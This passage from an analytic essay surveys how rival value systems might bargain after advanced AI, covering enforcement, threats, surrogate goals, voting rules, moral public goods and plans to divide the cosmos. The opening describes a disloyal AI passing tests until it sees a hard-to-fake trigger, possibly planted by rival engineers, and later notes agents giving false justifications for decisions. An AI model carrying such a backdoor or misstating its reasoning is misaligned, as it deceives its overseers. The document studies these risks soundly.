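To be that sure, each party would have to trust a system that its rival had helped build. Forethought's lock-in paper proposes running AI systems through simulated crises and inspecting their internal computations. It also describes how a disloyal system might pass these tests by behaving well until it saw a signal that it could easily recognize but testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. As remedies, the paper proposes closer supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears and better tools for reading a system's goals directly. But these procedures are designed for an institution checking its own systems. In a deal between rivals, one side's engineers might deliberately make the system respond to such a signal.

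*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more modest scheme, in which states would deploy AI agents that obey orders except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would write out its reasoning, identify the relevant clauses, compare possible readings, and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. This could reduce the need for intrusive inspections. Some past arms control deals failed because such inspections would expose military secrets. Each state would still need proof that the other was running the treaty-following version.

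An agent's written reasoning may also misdescribe how it reached its decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which language models correctly described how to identify customary international law but instead reached their answers by searching the general literature and relying on unsuitable sources. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also questions the assumption that an agent can consider whether an action is legal and refuse if it isn't. Maas and Olasunkanmi judged the agents of 2025 too brittle for the scheme. More capable agents should be better at legal reasoning, but they could also construct false justifications that no human lawyer would detect.

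### Before the enforcer exists

An enforcer has to be in place before power shifts. In the example, A would have no reason to accept one in the second year, when it could already expect 8.2 of the nine remaining units. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, and their main scenario assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create one. They suggest that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and be made more stable later. The parties would still need a way to hold the leader to its word while its lead was growing.

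Several weaker devices might help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which penalize a party for breaking its word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Smart contracts are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), software of this kind will probably be more useful in the short term than threats or norms addressed to AI agents. But many contracts depend on outside information, and users may find ways around them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that negotiate and execute their own contracts. One aim is to solve the hold-up problem, in which one party pays early and the other can then refuse to deliver.

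Contracts like these could secure money that the parties had deposited in advance, but they would not restrain a group strong enough to seize the computers that run them. The LessWrong post suggests that lie detectors might help by showing whether leaders meant to keep their treaties. However, A in the example could sincerely promise an even split, and its leaders would still have a motive to break the promise a year later. The post's other suggestion, a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others, addresses the problem more directly, but rivals would have to verify that the system would refuse before it became powerful.

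### Ambiguous clauses

An enforcer also has to decide what the agreement means. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favor a central source of interpretation for complex goals, so that AI systems in different places do not develop conflicting readings. This makes the choice of interpreter a political question. Rivals may agree on a word like "freedom" because each understands it differently, and a definitive ruling would then bind one of them to terms it never meant to accept.

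Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest much longer treaties, since AI agents can consult far more text than human officials. A treaty could set separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, close likely loopholes, and include provisions that apply only if a certain technology appears. They concede that extra text can introduce contradictions and that states can sometimes agree only on general terms.

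Legal skill may be the smaller obstacle. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, the briefs received average to superior scores, though judges found the substantive analysis weak. The parties could test a proposed AI judge on thousands of imaginary disputes before signing. That would prevent some surprises, but it would also expose disagreements that vague wording had let them ignore, and some deals would collapse as a result.

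### Durable bargains as lock-in

The more durable an agreement is, the longer its mistakes will last. Forethought's lock-in paper notes that an institution determined to keep its values from changing could forbid philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress. If its founders had wrongly decided that digital minds didn't matter, perhaps nobody could ever correct them. The enforcement system itself could involve that mistake, since repeatedly testing and resetting AI systems might seriously wrong them if they are sentient.

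Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary to stop a worse set of values from taking over permanently. But allowing amendments brings back part of the commitment problem. If a majority can change the division of resources, a group that expects to shrink is in B's position again. If every group must consent, any group that benefits from an early mistake can block its correction. The parties could entrench a minimum share for each group and leave everything else open to revision, which would reduce both dangers but not remove them.

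### Extortion

Technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could leave the parties no way to back down in a crisis.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger of threats with an example in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

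A threat can benefit the group that makes it even if it is never carried out. Suppose two groups with linear values are dividing one unit, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them half. Now suppose one group can commit to inflicting a loss of 0.4 on the other if talks fail, and would lose 0.1 itself by doing so. The Nash solution then gives the threatening group 0.65 and the other 0.35.

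Carried-out threats are worse, and on some moral views a few could cancel all the gains from trade. For example, 99% of resources might go to uses that are good on a given view, and 1% to carrying out threats against it. The total value is 99 − 1 = 98 if a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, but 99 − 100 = −1 if harm counts 100 times as much, which is worse than an empty universe. Harm could count this much because preventing suffering takes priority on that view, or because terrible things turn out to take far fewer resources to make than wonderful ones.

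Some views also limit how much value good things can add, and count bad things separately. Once a future reaches that limit, more galaxies full of happy people cannot make up for any harm. If there is an equal limit on how much value bad things can subtract, a large enough future may reach both limits and have no value overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about views that limit total value, weigh good and bad together, and do not give the bad much extra weight.

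They say they have not studied threats closely and that little public research exists, partly because discussing threats might encourage people to make them. Nobody has a good estimate of how often threats would be carried out. But the calculation does show that a bargaining system could produce enough trade to look very successful and still be a disaster according to some of the views it was meant to accommodate.

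### Defenses against threats

The parties could ask their enforcer to ban extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a ban would necessarily be acceptable to everyone and stable. Groups that are good at making threats would lose from it and might demand compensation for agreeing, which would itself be a kind of extortion. The ban would also need a workable definition of extortion. Someone might fill a galaxy with wild animals because they love wilderness, or to threaten an opponent who cares about animal suffering. The galaxies could look identical, so the enforcer would have to judge motives.

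Another defense is to commit never to give in. If Alice must spend money to hurt Bob and knows he won't give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. The policy fails if she doesn't believe him, or if she has already committed to punishing any refusal, in which case both commitments take effect and the harm occurs in full. Each side also has a reason to commit before the other does. And a group that rejected every demand backed by force would reject some reasonable ones. In the opening example, B backs its demand for an even split with a willingness to fight, and if A refused on principle, each would end up with 4.9 instead of 5.

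A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless if they happen. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice threatening to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has less reason to resist it.

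Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction in 101 scenarios. They wanted a model to give in to threats to burn money (the surrogate threats) exactly as often as it had originally given in to equivalent ordinary threats. Just explaining the idea to the model worked badly. Training it on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. In that method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals.

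The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 separate scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. The tests also had no live opponent, so they do not show whether a real extortionist would switch to the harmless threat.

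Alice has no reason to switch, since both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly more resistant to real threats, but this would change how the agent handled them even if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal. She must also believe that the agent cares about burned money. A surrogate goal protects Bob from destruction, but Alice can still extort him, because he pays whenever his agent gives in.

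Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the instructions parties give their representatives that leave no party worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have behaved. For example, two groups might agree to simulate any war their AI negotiators would otherwise start, and to accept the result without fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines when self-interested players would choose to renegotiate in this way. It assumes that the players act through computer programs that can read one another's code, which it acknowledges is an idealization. To come close to this, rival groups would have to open their systems to each other. The loser of a simulated war would also need a reason to accept the result, since it would still have its real army.

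## Decision rules: majorities, vetoes, taxes and lotteries

Dividing territory cannot settle some disputes. For example, the law either permits people to create digital minds that suffer or it doesn't, and a group that regards those minds as victims will not accept protecting only half of them. Fearon thought that side payments or taking turns could resolve most disputes of this kind. But groups that live under common institutions still need a rule for deciding when a proposal passes, and the choice of rule can determine who gets what.

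### Majority rule

Simple majority rule counts supporters without regard to how much they care. Suppose a hundred people vote on whether to ban an activity. Sixty find it mildly distasteful and would each gain 1 from a ban. The other forty build their lives around it and would each lose 10. The ban passes, for a total gain of 60 and a total loss of 400. Forethought warns that a majority could similarly ban goods on a cosmic scale that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly.

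The forty could try to buy the eleven extra votes they need to defeat the ban, and each of those eleven voters would want only slightly more than 1 in return. Such deals are harder to make when people vote mainly to show loyalty to their own side, a pattern Forethought lists as a separate danger. A bloc that expects to win every future vote also has little need for favors from the losers.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

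In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority people would want to require if they didn't yet know which votes they would lose. They distinguished two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from other people's actions. Decision-making costs are what the person expects to spend on taking part in the decision, mostly time and effort.

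The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* begins with a town where any single resident can order street repairs at public expense. Each resident pays only a fraction of the bill for their own street, so the town spends far too much on roads. External costs, which a decision imposes on people who didn't agree to it, fall as the rule requires more people to agree. They reach zero under unanimity because nobody will consent to being harmed.

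Bargaining, however, becomes much harder as the required majority approaches unanimity. At lower thresholds, a coalition can respond to an excessive demand by turning to someone else. When everyone must consent, each person has an incentive to hold out for the whole gain. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, acknowledges that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs are considered.

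The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. For illustration, let *q* be the share of members who must agree, and let the total cost to one member be

100(1 − *q*)² + 50*q*⁴

The first term is the external cost and the second is the decision-making cost. The total is lowest, at about 21, when 68% must agree, compared with 28 under a bare majority and 50 under unanimity. The best threshold would rise to 92% if bad decisions could do ten times as much harm, and fall to 47% if they could do only a fifth as much as first assumed.

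Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away property or basic rights, and lower thresholds for routine matters such as fire safety. They see nothing special about a 51% majority. They also argue that people would rather leave a matter to private choice than accept collective control under a rule that protects them too little.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory is of limited use for groups with opposed values. It assumes that people don't know whether they will usually win or lose, and they say it has little relevance where a sharp religious, ethnic or class division gives one predictable coalition a clear advantage from the start.

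The other difficulty is that unanimity protects people only from new collective decisions. An animal welfarist with a veto can stop the state from building factory farms but can't close existing private ones. Buchanan and Tullock recognize that unanimity would remove every external cost only if it were required for private decisions as well as public ones. Under that rule, nobody could do anything that anyone else objected to.

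### Vetoes and the status quo

Vetoes favor whoever prefers the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of government on this fact. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The winset of the status quo is the set of alternatives that could defeat it. A smaller winset means more stable policy, and an empty one means that nothing can change.

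In a simple example, three groups must decide what percentage of all reachable planets to leave wild. The current rule is 20%. Their ideals are 30%, 60% and 90%, and each group prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The first group will accept anything between 20% and 40%, since 40% is as far from its ideal as 20% is. The other two will accept anything above 20%. If all three have vetoes, the winset (the range of options that could replace the current rule) runs from 20% to 40%. If any two can decide, it runs from 20% to 100%. If a fourth group with an ideal of 10% joins and all four have vetoes, no change is possible.

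The group at 60% does not affect the first of these results. It accepts everything that the groups on either side of it both accept, so removing its veto would not enlarge the winset. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because ten vetoes held by groups with similar aims may block fewer changes than two held by groups whose aims are far apart.

Tsebelis illustrates the effect of removing vetoes with the European Community, where an informal agreement had let each government block legislation. In 1987 the member states adopted qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. These governments had already agreed on the goal of a single market, so the case is weaker evidence about groups that disagree over goals.

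For Tsebelis, whether stability is good depends on what one thinks of the status quo. People who like it should want many distant veto players, and people who dislike it should want few. A blocked system may still change, because judges or officials may start making the law themselves, or the government or the regime may fall. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, describes Tsebelis's theory as the main competitor to Lijphart's classification of democracies, which is more favorable to shared power.

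Where no rules exist yet, the people drafting them can partly choose the status quo that a veto would protect. A treaty on space could let anyone settle a galaxy until all parties agree on limits, or forbid settlement until all parties agree on terms. Every group has the same veto in both versions, but the first favors groups in a hurry to expand and the second favors those who want the galaxies left alone. A constitution can also limit a veto to delaying a decision, as Belgium's does.

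### Measuring voting power

Seats are a poor guide to influence under any of these rules. The Banzhaf index instead measures how often a member's vote is decisive, by counting the combinations of other members' votes in which that member would determine the result. Dividing this count by the number of possible combinations gives the absolute index, which is the probability that the member is decisive if everyone else votes by tossing a coin (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004, *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*). Dividing it by the sum of all members' counts gives the member's share of power.

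Three parties, A, B and C, hold 45, 35 and 20 of 100 seats. The table lists the parties whose withdrawal would defeat a proposal, first when it needs 51 votes to pass and then when it also needs the consent of both A and B.

| Parties in favor | Simple majority | Majority plus consent of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | A, C | Proposal fails |
| B and C | B, C | Proposal fails |
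| A, B and C | None | A, B |
| **Share of power** | **One third each** | **A ½, B ½, C 0** |

Under simple majority, each party is decisive twice, so party C has as much power as a party more than twice its size. Under the second rule, it keeps its 20 seats but has no power. A minimum share of seats can therefore give a small group no power if the larger groups hold vetoes. Weighted votes can also leave a small group powerless, even without vetoes. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the original European Council of Ministers, but that vote could never change a result.

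A's and B's shares of power each rise from a third to a half, but C's loss of influence gives them no more influence than before. Under both rules, each is decisive in two of the four ways the other parties could vote. If everyone voted by coin toss, half of all proposals would pass under the first rule and a quarter under the second. *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005) traces a long history of researchers mistakenly treating influence as a share of a fixed prize.

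Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption that people vote as if by coin toss against American and European elections and rejected it, because it predicts too many close results in large districts. The assumption is even less plausible for hostile groups. If A and B always oppose each other, C decides every question under simple majority, and nothing passes under the second rule. Researchers have nevertheless used measures of this kind to examine the rules at Stormont, Northern Ireland's assembly, as a later section describes.

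### Moral public goods

Groups also have to decide what everyone must pay for. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods in 1962, using poverty relief as his example. He would benefit equally whether he or someone else paid for it, so he and others might all be willing to give only if everyone else did.

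Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to the distant future. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as happy civilizations. Everyone is quite selfish, valuing a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and any galaxy of the shared good at 1. Acting alone, they all choose simulations and get 1,000 each. If they all switch, each gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much, because each person values all million galaxies of the shared good.

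Any one owner would do better still by not switching while the others do. That owner would get 999,999 from the other galaxies and 1,000 from their own, or 1,000,999 in all. Every owner has this incentive to free-ride, and if they all act on it, each is back at 1,000.

### Why contracts don't stop free-riding

One apparent solution is an assurance contract, which binds those who sign it only if enough others sign. Requiring everyone to sign prevents free-riding, but then a single refusal or mistake stops the contract from taking effect. If only 90% must sign, people can decline and hope that enough others will sign.

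Forethought calculates what would happen with 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. The contract takes a dollar from each person who signs, provided that at least 900 do. If exactly 899 others sign, one more signature produces $900 of the shared good. That is worth $9 to the signer, for a net gain of $8. If 900 or more others sign, the signature merely costs a dollar. A person is therefore indifferent between signing and refusing when

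8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(900 or more others sign)

In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only 33% of the time. If people's values stay the same, a larger population makes success more likely, because the gains grow with the number of people, but doesn't guarantee it. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% of private spending, each would get $900 of benefit for a dollar, yet the chance of success is 0.001%. If they value it at 0.1%, the chance is 99%, so contracts can work, but only when the gains are enormous.

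Some variants pay signers a small reward if the contract fails. The reward does little to discourage free-riders, who hope the contract will succeed without them. Other variants match each donation from a central fund, but someone has to pay into that fund. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that certain one-round voluntary schemes cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds.

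Advanced technology could make the problem worse by letting people who expect an offer alter their own minds so that they no longer value the shared good. The organizers would then leave them out, and others would pay for the good they had originally wanted. Organizers could respond by promising to deal only with the whole group of people who had ever valued the good, but they would have to make that promise before anyone changed. The result is another race to commit first, like the one between people who make threats and people who refuse to give in.

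### Spread power and the ability to tax

Forethought therefore prefers taxation, which makes free-riders pay. It also favors spreading power widely, because joint funding is worthwhile only if the number of people paying exceeds the ratio of private to shared value. In the galaxy example, 500 owners would each get 500 if they all funded the shared good, compared with 1,000 if they ran simulations instead. A dictator owning all million galaxies would get a million from the shared good, compared with a billion from simulations.

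A second example adds basic goods such as food and shelter, which matter greatly at first and then much less. In it, total wealth is $100 trillion, and people value their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
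| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power does not affect the shared good here unless people can also act together. Forethought therefore opposes both complete private control of resources and a world of millions of independent states that nobody can tax.

Taxation raises the problems of voting again, because someone must choose what the money buys. Forethought concedes that a democratic government may ignore the shared goods a minority values while taxing its members for goods they don't care about. Coalitions might also fund things that others abhor or think worthless, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers or vast nature reserves. Forethought expects this to matter less than the gains because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is a reasonable guess about populations in general, but sharing is hardest when values are opposed.

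People may also prefer a narrower good to the one everyone shares. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values spending on the nation a hundred times as much as spending on the universal good. This person would rather join a billion fellow nationalists in funding the nation than ten billion people in funding the universal good, because the larger group is only ten times the size. Governments could let taxpayers choose from a list of approved goods so that nobody has to fund something they abhor, but many people would probably pick the item closest to their own group's interests.

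### When the result fails

The case for spreading power and for taxing depends on how much more people give to moral goods when their contributions achieve more. Joint funding makes each contribution go further, since in the galaxy example each person gives up one galaxy and gets a million. But people today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity when they learn that charities do more good per dollar than they thought. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to moral goods, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth changes the total that goes to those goods.

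Diminishing returns on personal spending can make concentrated power better for the shared good than power spread among people who act separately. A dictator can soon satisfy nearly all his own wants and spend the rest of his money on moral aims, whereas a billion people each have their own wants to satisfy first. For several plausible utility functions, Forethought finds that the least money goes to the shared good when many people act separately, more when a dictator decides, and the most when many people act together.

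Even the last part of that ranking can fail. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person values the first unit they spend on themselves 200 times as much as a unit spent on the shared good, but gets nothing from further private spending. A dictator would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred people acting together would each keep one unit and spend 900 on the shared good. If they all gave up their private units, each would get 100 units of the shared good in return for one, which is less than the 200 that the private unit is worth to them.

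Shared funding also has no role if everyone's values converge completely, since people would then pay for the same things anyway, or if they diverge so far that no shared goods are left to fund. A more speculative idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, would make it matter less how power is spread on Earth. It assumes that the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike, so that each one's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. A dictator who accepted this reasoning, which depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, would have reason to fund goods that all of these agents value, because his own free-riding would be evidence that the others will free-ride too.

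### Lotteries

A group that would lose every vote might prefer to draw lots. Under the simplest rule, each group's chance of making the decision equals its share of the votes. Party C, with 20 seats, would decide one question in five on average, whether or not A and B were allies. No group could hold out for a better deal, and voters would have no reason to support anything but their first choice.

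A lottery is much more attractive for frequent decisions than for a single one. Over a hundred decisions, C could expect to make about twenty and would almost certainly make at least eight. With only one decision, C has an 80% chance of getting nothing. The choices that matter most for lock-in may be one-time decisions, and the winner of an early draw could use it to abolish later draws.

Lotteries also give small groups a chance to do something that everyone else considers a catastrophe. A sect with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of imposing its plan on everyone. The other groups could exclude the worst options before the draw, but each group would want a say in which options to exclude, which amounts to a veto.

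A lottery among favorites also ignores compromises. Suppose parties A, B and C have 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, and each party's chance of winning equals its share. If each values its own ideal at 100, the others' ideals at 0 and a compromise at 60, the lottery is worth 45 to A, 35 to B and 20 to C, so all three would prefer the compromise. They could get it by bargaining first and drawing lots only if the talks failed. With that fallback, supporters of the status quo could not win simply by stalling. But a party with 70% of the votes would value the lottery at 70 and could refuse the compromise.

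When resources can be divided, a lottery can waste nearly half of what each side could have had. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a split between humans and digital minds, which could get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources. If the digital minds got 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and ordinary humans might still get over 90% of the value of keeping everything. A coin toss for all the resources would give each side an expected value of only about half.

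### Sharing out the decisions

Groups can also divide the decisions among themselves. With twenty decisions, parties holding 45, 35 and 20 of 100 seats could control nine, seven and four of them, taking turns to choose which. This works well when groups care about different things. Suppose two groups face ten decisions. Each group values winning five of them at 10 points apiece and the other five at 1 point apiece, and the five that matter most to one group matter least to the other. Under majority rule, a group with 51% of the votes could win all ten and get 55 points, while the other got none. If each group controls the five decisions it cares about most, each gets 50 points.

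To take turns making decisions, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as one decision. A group could gain by splitting a matter it didn't care about into several decisions, so that its rivals used up their turns, or by bundling several important matters into one. Decisions also affect each other. For example, the group that controls the budget can frustrate the group that controls the schools. If both groups care most about the same question, the first turn settles it, so they would still have to fight or draw lots for that turn. Taking turns also doesn't stop a group from using its own decisions to do something the others abhor.

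### Voters who can copy themselves

Most of these rules depend on counting people, and digital minds could make that count easy to manipulate. Software is quick to copy, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If every mind had one vote, the digital minds would then be entitled to political control, including over taxes and property.

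The problem would arise even if the first digital voters were copies of ordinary citizens. In a town of 1,000 people that votes 600 to 400, the losing side needs only 201 loyal copies to win by 601 to 600. The other side can then make copies of its own, and the side that can afford more computers wins. Parents can also create future voters, but children take many years to grow up and often disagree with their parents.

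Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a society able to mass-produce minds loyal to any cause must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate their creation. The state could set quotas or require a bond large enough to support each new mind. It could also reduce the incentive for illegal copying by limiting the political power of illegal copies. The obvious change to voting is to make the creator of a copy share a single vote with it. In the example, the 400 would then still have only 400 votes after making their 201 copies.

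Vote-sharing would leave one of a million copies with a millionth of a vote, even after years of separate life had given it its own interests and opinions. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two minds with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they argue that equal status need not mean equal treatment, and that humans would accept similar limits if they could duplicate themselves. The rule also doesn't cover newly designed minds that aren't copies of anyone. If such minds get full votes, people will design new supporters instead of copying existing ones. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objects to the alternative of one vote per copy because it would force severe limits on legal copying, and many people would want to make copies for reasons unrelated to politics.

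Shulman and Bostrom also suggest using the technique to protect a settlement. Its founders could create enough happy digital minds to form a large majority that wants to uphold its rules, including the rights of humans. This might last longer than a written guarantee, but it is unclear whether consent means anything from a mind designed to give it. Rival groups would also have to agree on what those minds should want before anyone built them.

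Copying would affect some decision rules more than others. Under majority rule, extra copies matter only if they change which side wins. In a lottery weighted by votes, every extra copy improves its side's chances. A named group's veto or fixed share of decisions does not depend on its numbers, but someone has to decide which minds belong to the group.

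## Proposals to divide territory and resources among value systems

Groups have to make fewer joint decisions if each governs its own territory. Ethnic federations and Belgium's self-governing communities, which later sections examine, apply this idea within a country. Several writers have proposed dividing everything humanity could ever reach in the same way. Any such plan must specify who draws the borders, which rules bind every territory, who enforces those rules, and whether people can leave.

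### Dividing the cosmos by distance

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) sorts values into "mundane" ones, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, and "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Mundane values concern the near future and the physical world, and can be fully satisfied with limited resources. Exotic values gain in proportion to the resources devoted to them, but those resources can come billions of years later, and simulated worlds may serve these values equally well. Nardo therefore assigns Earth and its surroundings to mundane values and successive shells of space to increasingly exotic ones. Life on Earth would still include ordinary jobs, but not factory farming or extreme poverty. Farther out, people would live for centuries or have mechanical bodies. The outermost shell would hold matter arranged purely to maximize some value, perhaps with nobody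 living there.

Nardo finds this outcome attractive but unlikely, because it depends on four premises.

| Premise | Nardo's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division, and nothing else dominates | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

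Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive, and it is valid only if each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

Nardo supports the first premise by arguing that markets, bargaining, war, an autocrat with both kinds of values, and a superintelligence acting on humanity's considered wishes would all produce the same division. The argument is least convincing for war. Nardo expects each side to fight hardest for the resources it values most, but whoever conquered Earth would also control the launch sites needed to reach other galaxies. The last premise gets the lowest probability because either side's values might change and nobody knows whether attack or defense would be easier across interstellar distances.

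The two kinds of values could also take turns, with mundane values governing everywhere for a million years and exotic values afterwards. Nardo rejects this because someone would eventually arrive on Earth to convert its inhabitants into something else.

Baum and Owe (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reach a similar design in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* from a different question: if people could replace all life on Earth with something morally superior in every respect, should they? They propose preserving Earth and some of its surroundings and "radically optimizing" the rest of the universe, which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should run, what to optimize for, and what should happen inside the preserve. The preserve could include the entire Milky Way and still leave out almost all of the universe. In return,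 life from Earth would give up expanding beyond it.

Keeping Earth as a preserve would also limit the damage from a faulty AI. An AI that misunderstood an instruction to maximize happiness might fill the galaxies with worthless smiley faces, but Earth would survive if the AI respected the boundary. Baum and Owe admit that they can't refute someone who would optimize Earth too. People who want to leave the whole cosmos as it is would get only the preserve. Baum and Owe are more dismissive of this group, arguing that a living planet is worth far more than a dead one.

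This plan still requires agreement on a single moral standard for everything outside the preserve. One variant avoids that by dividing the outer cosmos into slices that radiate from Earth, one for each faction. The slices need not be equal, and Baum and Owe leave their sizes to a later moral or political process. The factions would then be bargaining over shares, and the more powerful ones would have an advantage.

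Trade would produce the split described earlier, in which most people get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought expect superintelligence to make the contracts reliable and the negotiations easy.

### Individual shares and voluntary communities

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its authors recommend but do not predict, starts by giving each individual a claim to part of the reachable universe. These claims are worth about one ten-billionth of it on average, and people can eventually sell them.

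*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the rich would buy up the galaxies. It compares the plan to Russia's privatization after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control within a decade. It argues that the stakes would be higher in space because energy would determine how long people could live, so the owner of a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

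The essay proposes banning sales. This would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also prevent a utilitarian from swapping a piece of the Milky Way for a more distant galaxy, and the Milky Way split depends on that trade. The essay also proposes allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell of the same thickness to a later process. The second region would have seven times the volume of the first, and the tenth would have 271 times, so later generations would decide almost everything and could fight over each new shell.

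In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework for utopia in which people could found whatever communities they liked, and others would be free to join or leave. The framework assigns no territory to particular values. A community could be communist or puritan, and because its members had consented, it could restrict them in ways that Nozick would never allow a state to. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave.

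Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Some want to force everyone into their ideal community, some want to persuade everyone to join it, and some only want it to exist somewhere. His framework suits the last group and has room for the persuaders, but it excludes those who would use force. It therefore offers little to people who think that everyone must live by the true faith.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, points out that today's world is far from this ideal, because states restrict migration and own nearly all the land where people could start a new society. Ramsahoye wants a right to enter communities as well as to leave them, and a way to found new ones. A right to leave is of little use to someone no other community will admit. But a small monastery required to admit every applicant might soon be unable to maintain its religious way of life.

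| Design | Who draws the borders | Rules for every territory | Enforcement | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified Utopia | Markets, bargaining, war or a single ruler | Left open | AI-backed contracts or strong defenses | Mainly after death |
| Earth-Cosmos Binary | A later process | Leave the preserve intact | Left open | Left open |
| Milky Way split | Traders | Left open | Contracts backed by superintelligence | Left open |
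| *AI 2040* | Holders of individual claims | No slavery or torture | Possibly an AI on every space probe | Possibly a right to leave |
| Nozick's framework | Founders of communities | No aggression, freedom to leave | A central authority | Guaranteed |

### Enforcing rules across space

A central authority like Nozick's could not police distant galaxies. If one colony conquered another, neighboring colonies might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the response to the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives a similar example involving trade. Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to create blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out.

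Forethought therefore develops a suggestion from *AI 2040* that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI to act as a "nightwatchman". The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that protects people from force, theft and broken contracts and does nothing else. The AI would work as follows:

- It would keep overwhelming power in the colony and monitor new industry and new AI systems that might threaten its control.
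- It would stop anyone there from seizing other people's property, causing astronomical suffering, or trying to destroy the universe, if physics permits that.
- It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed limits on racing.
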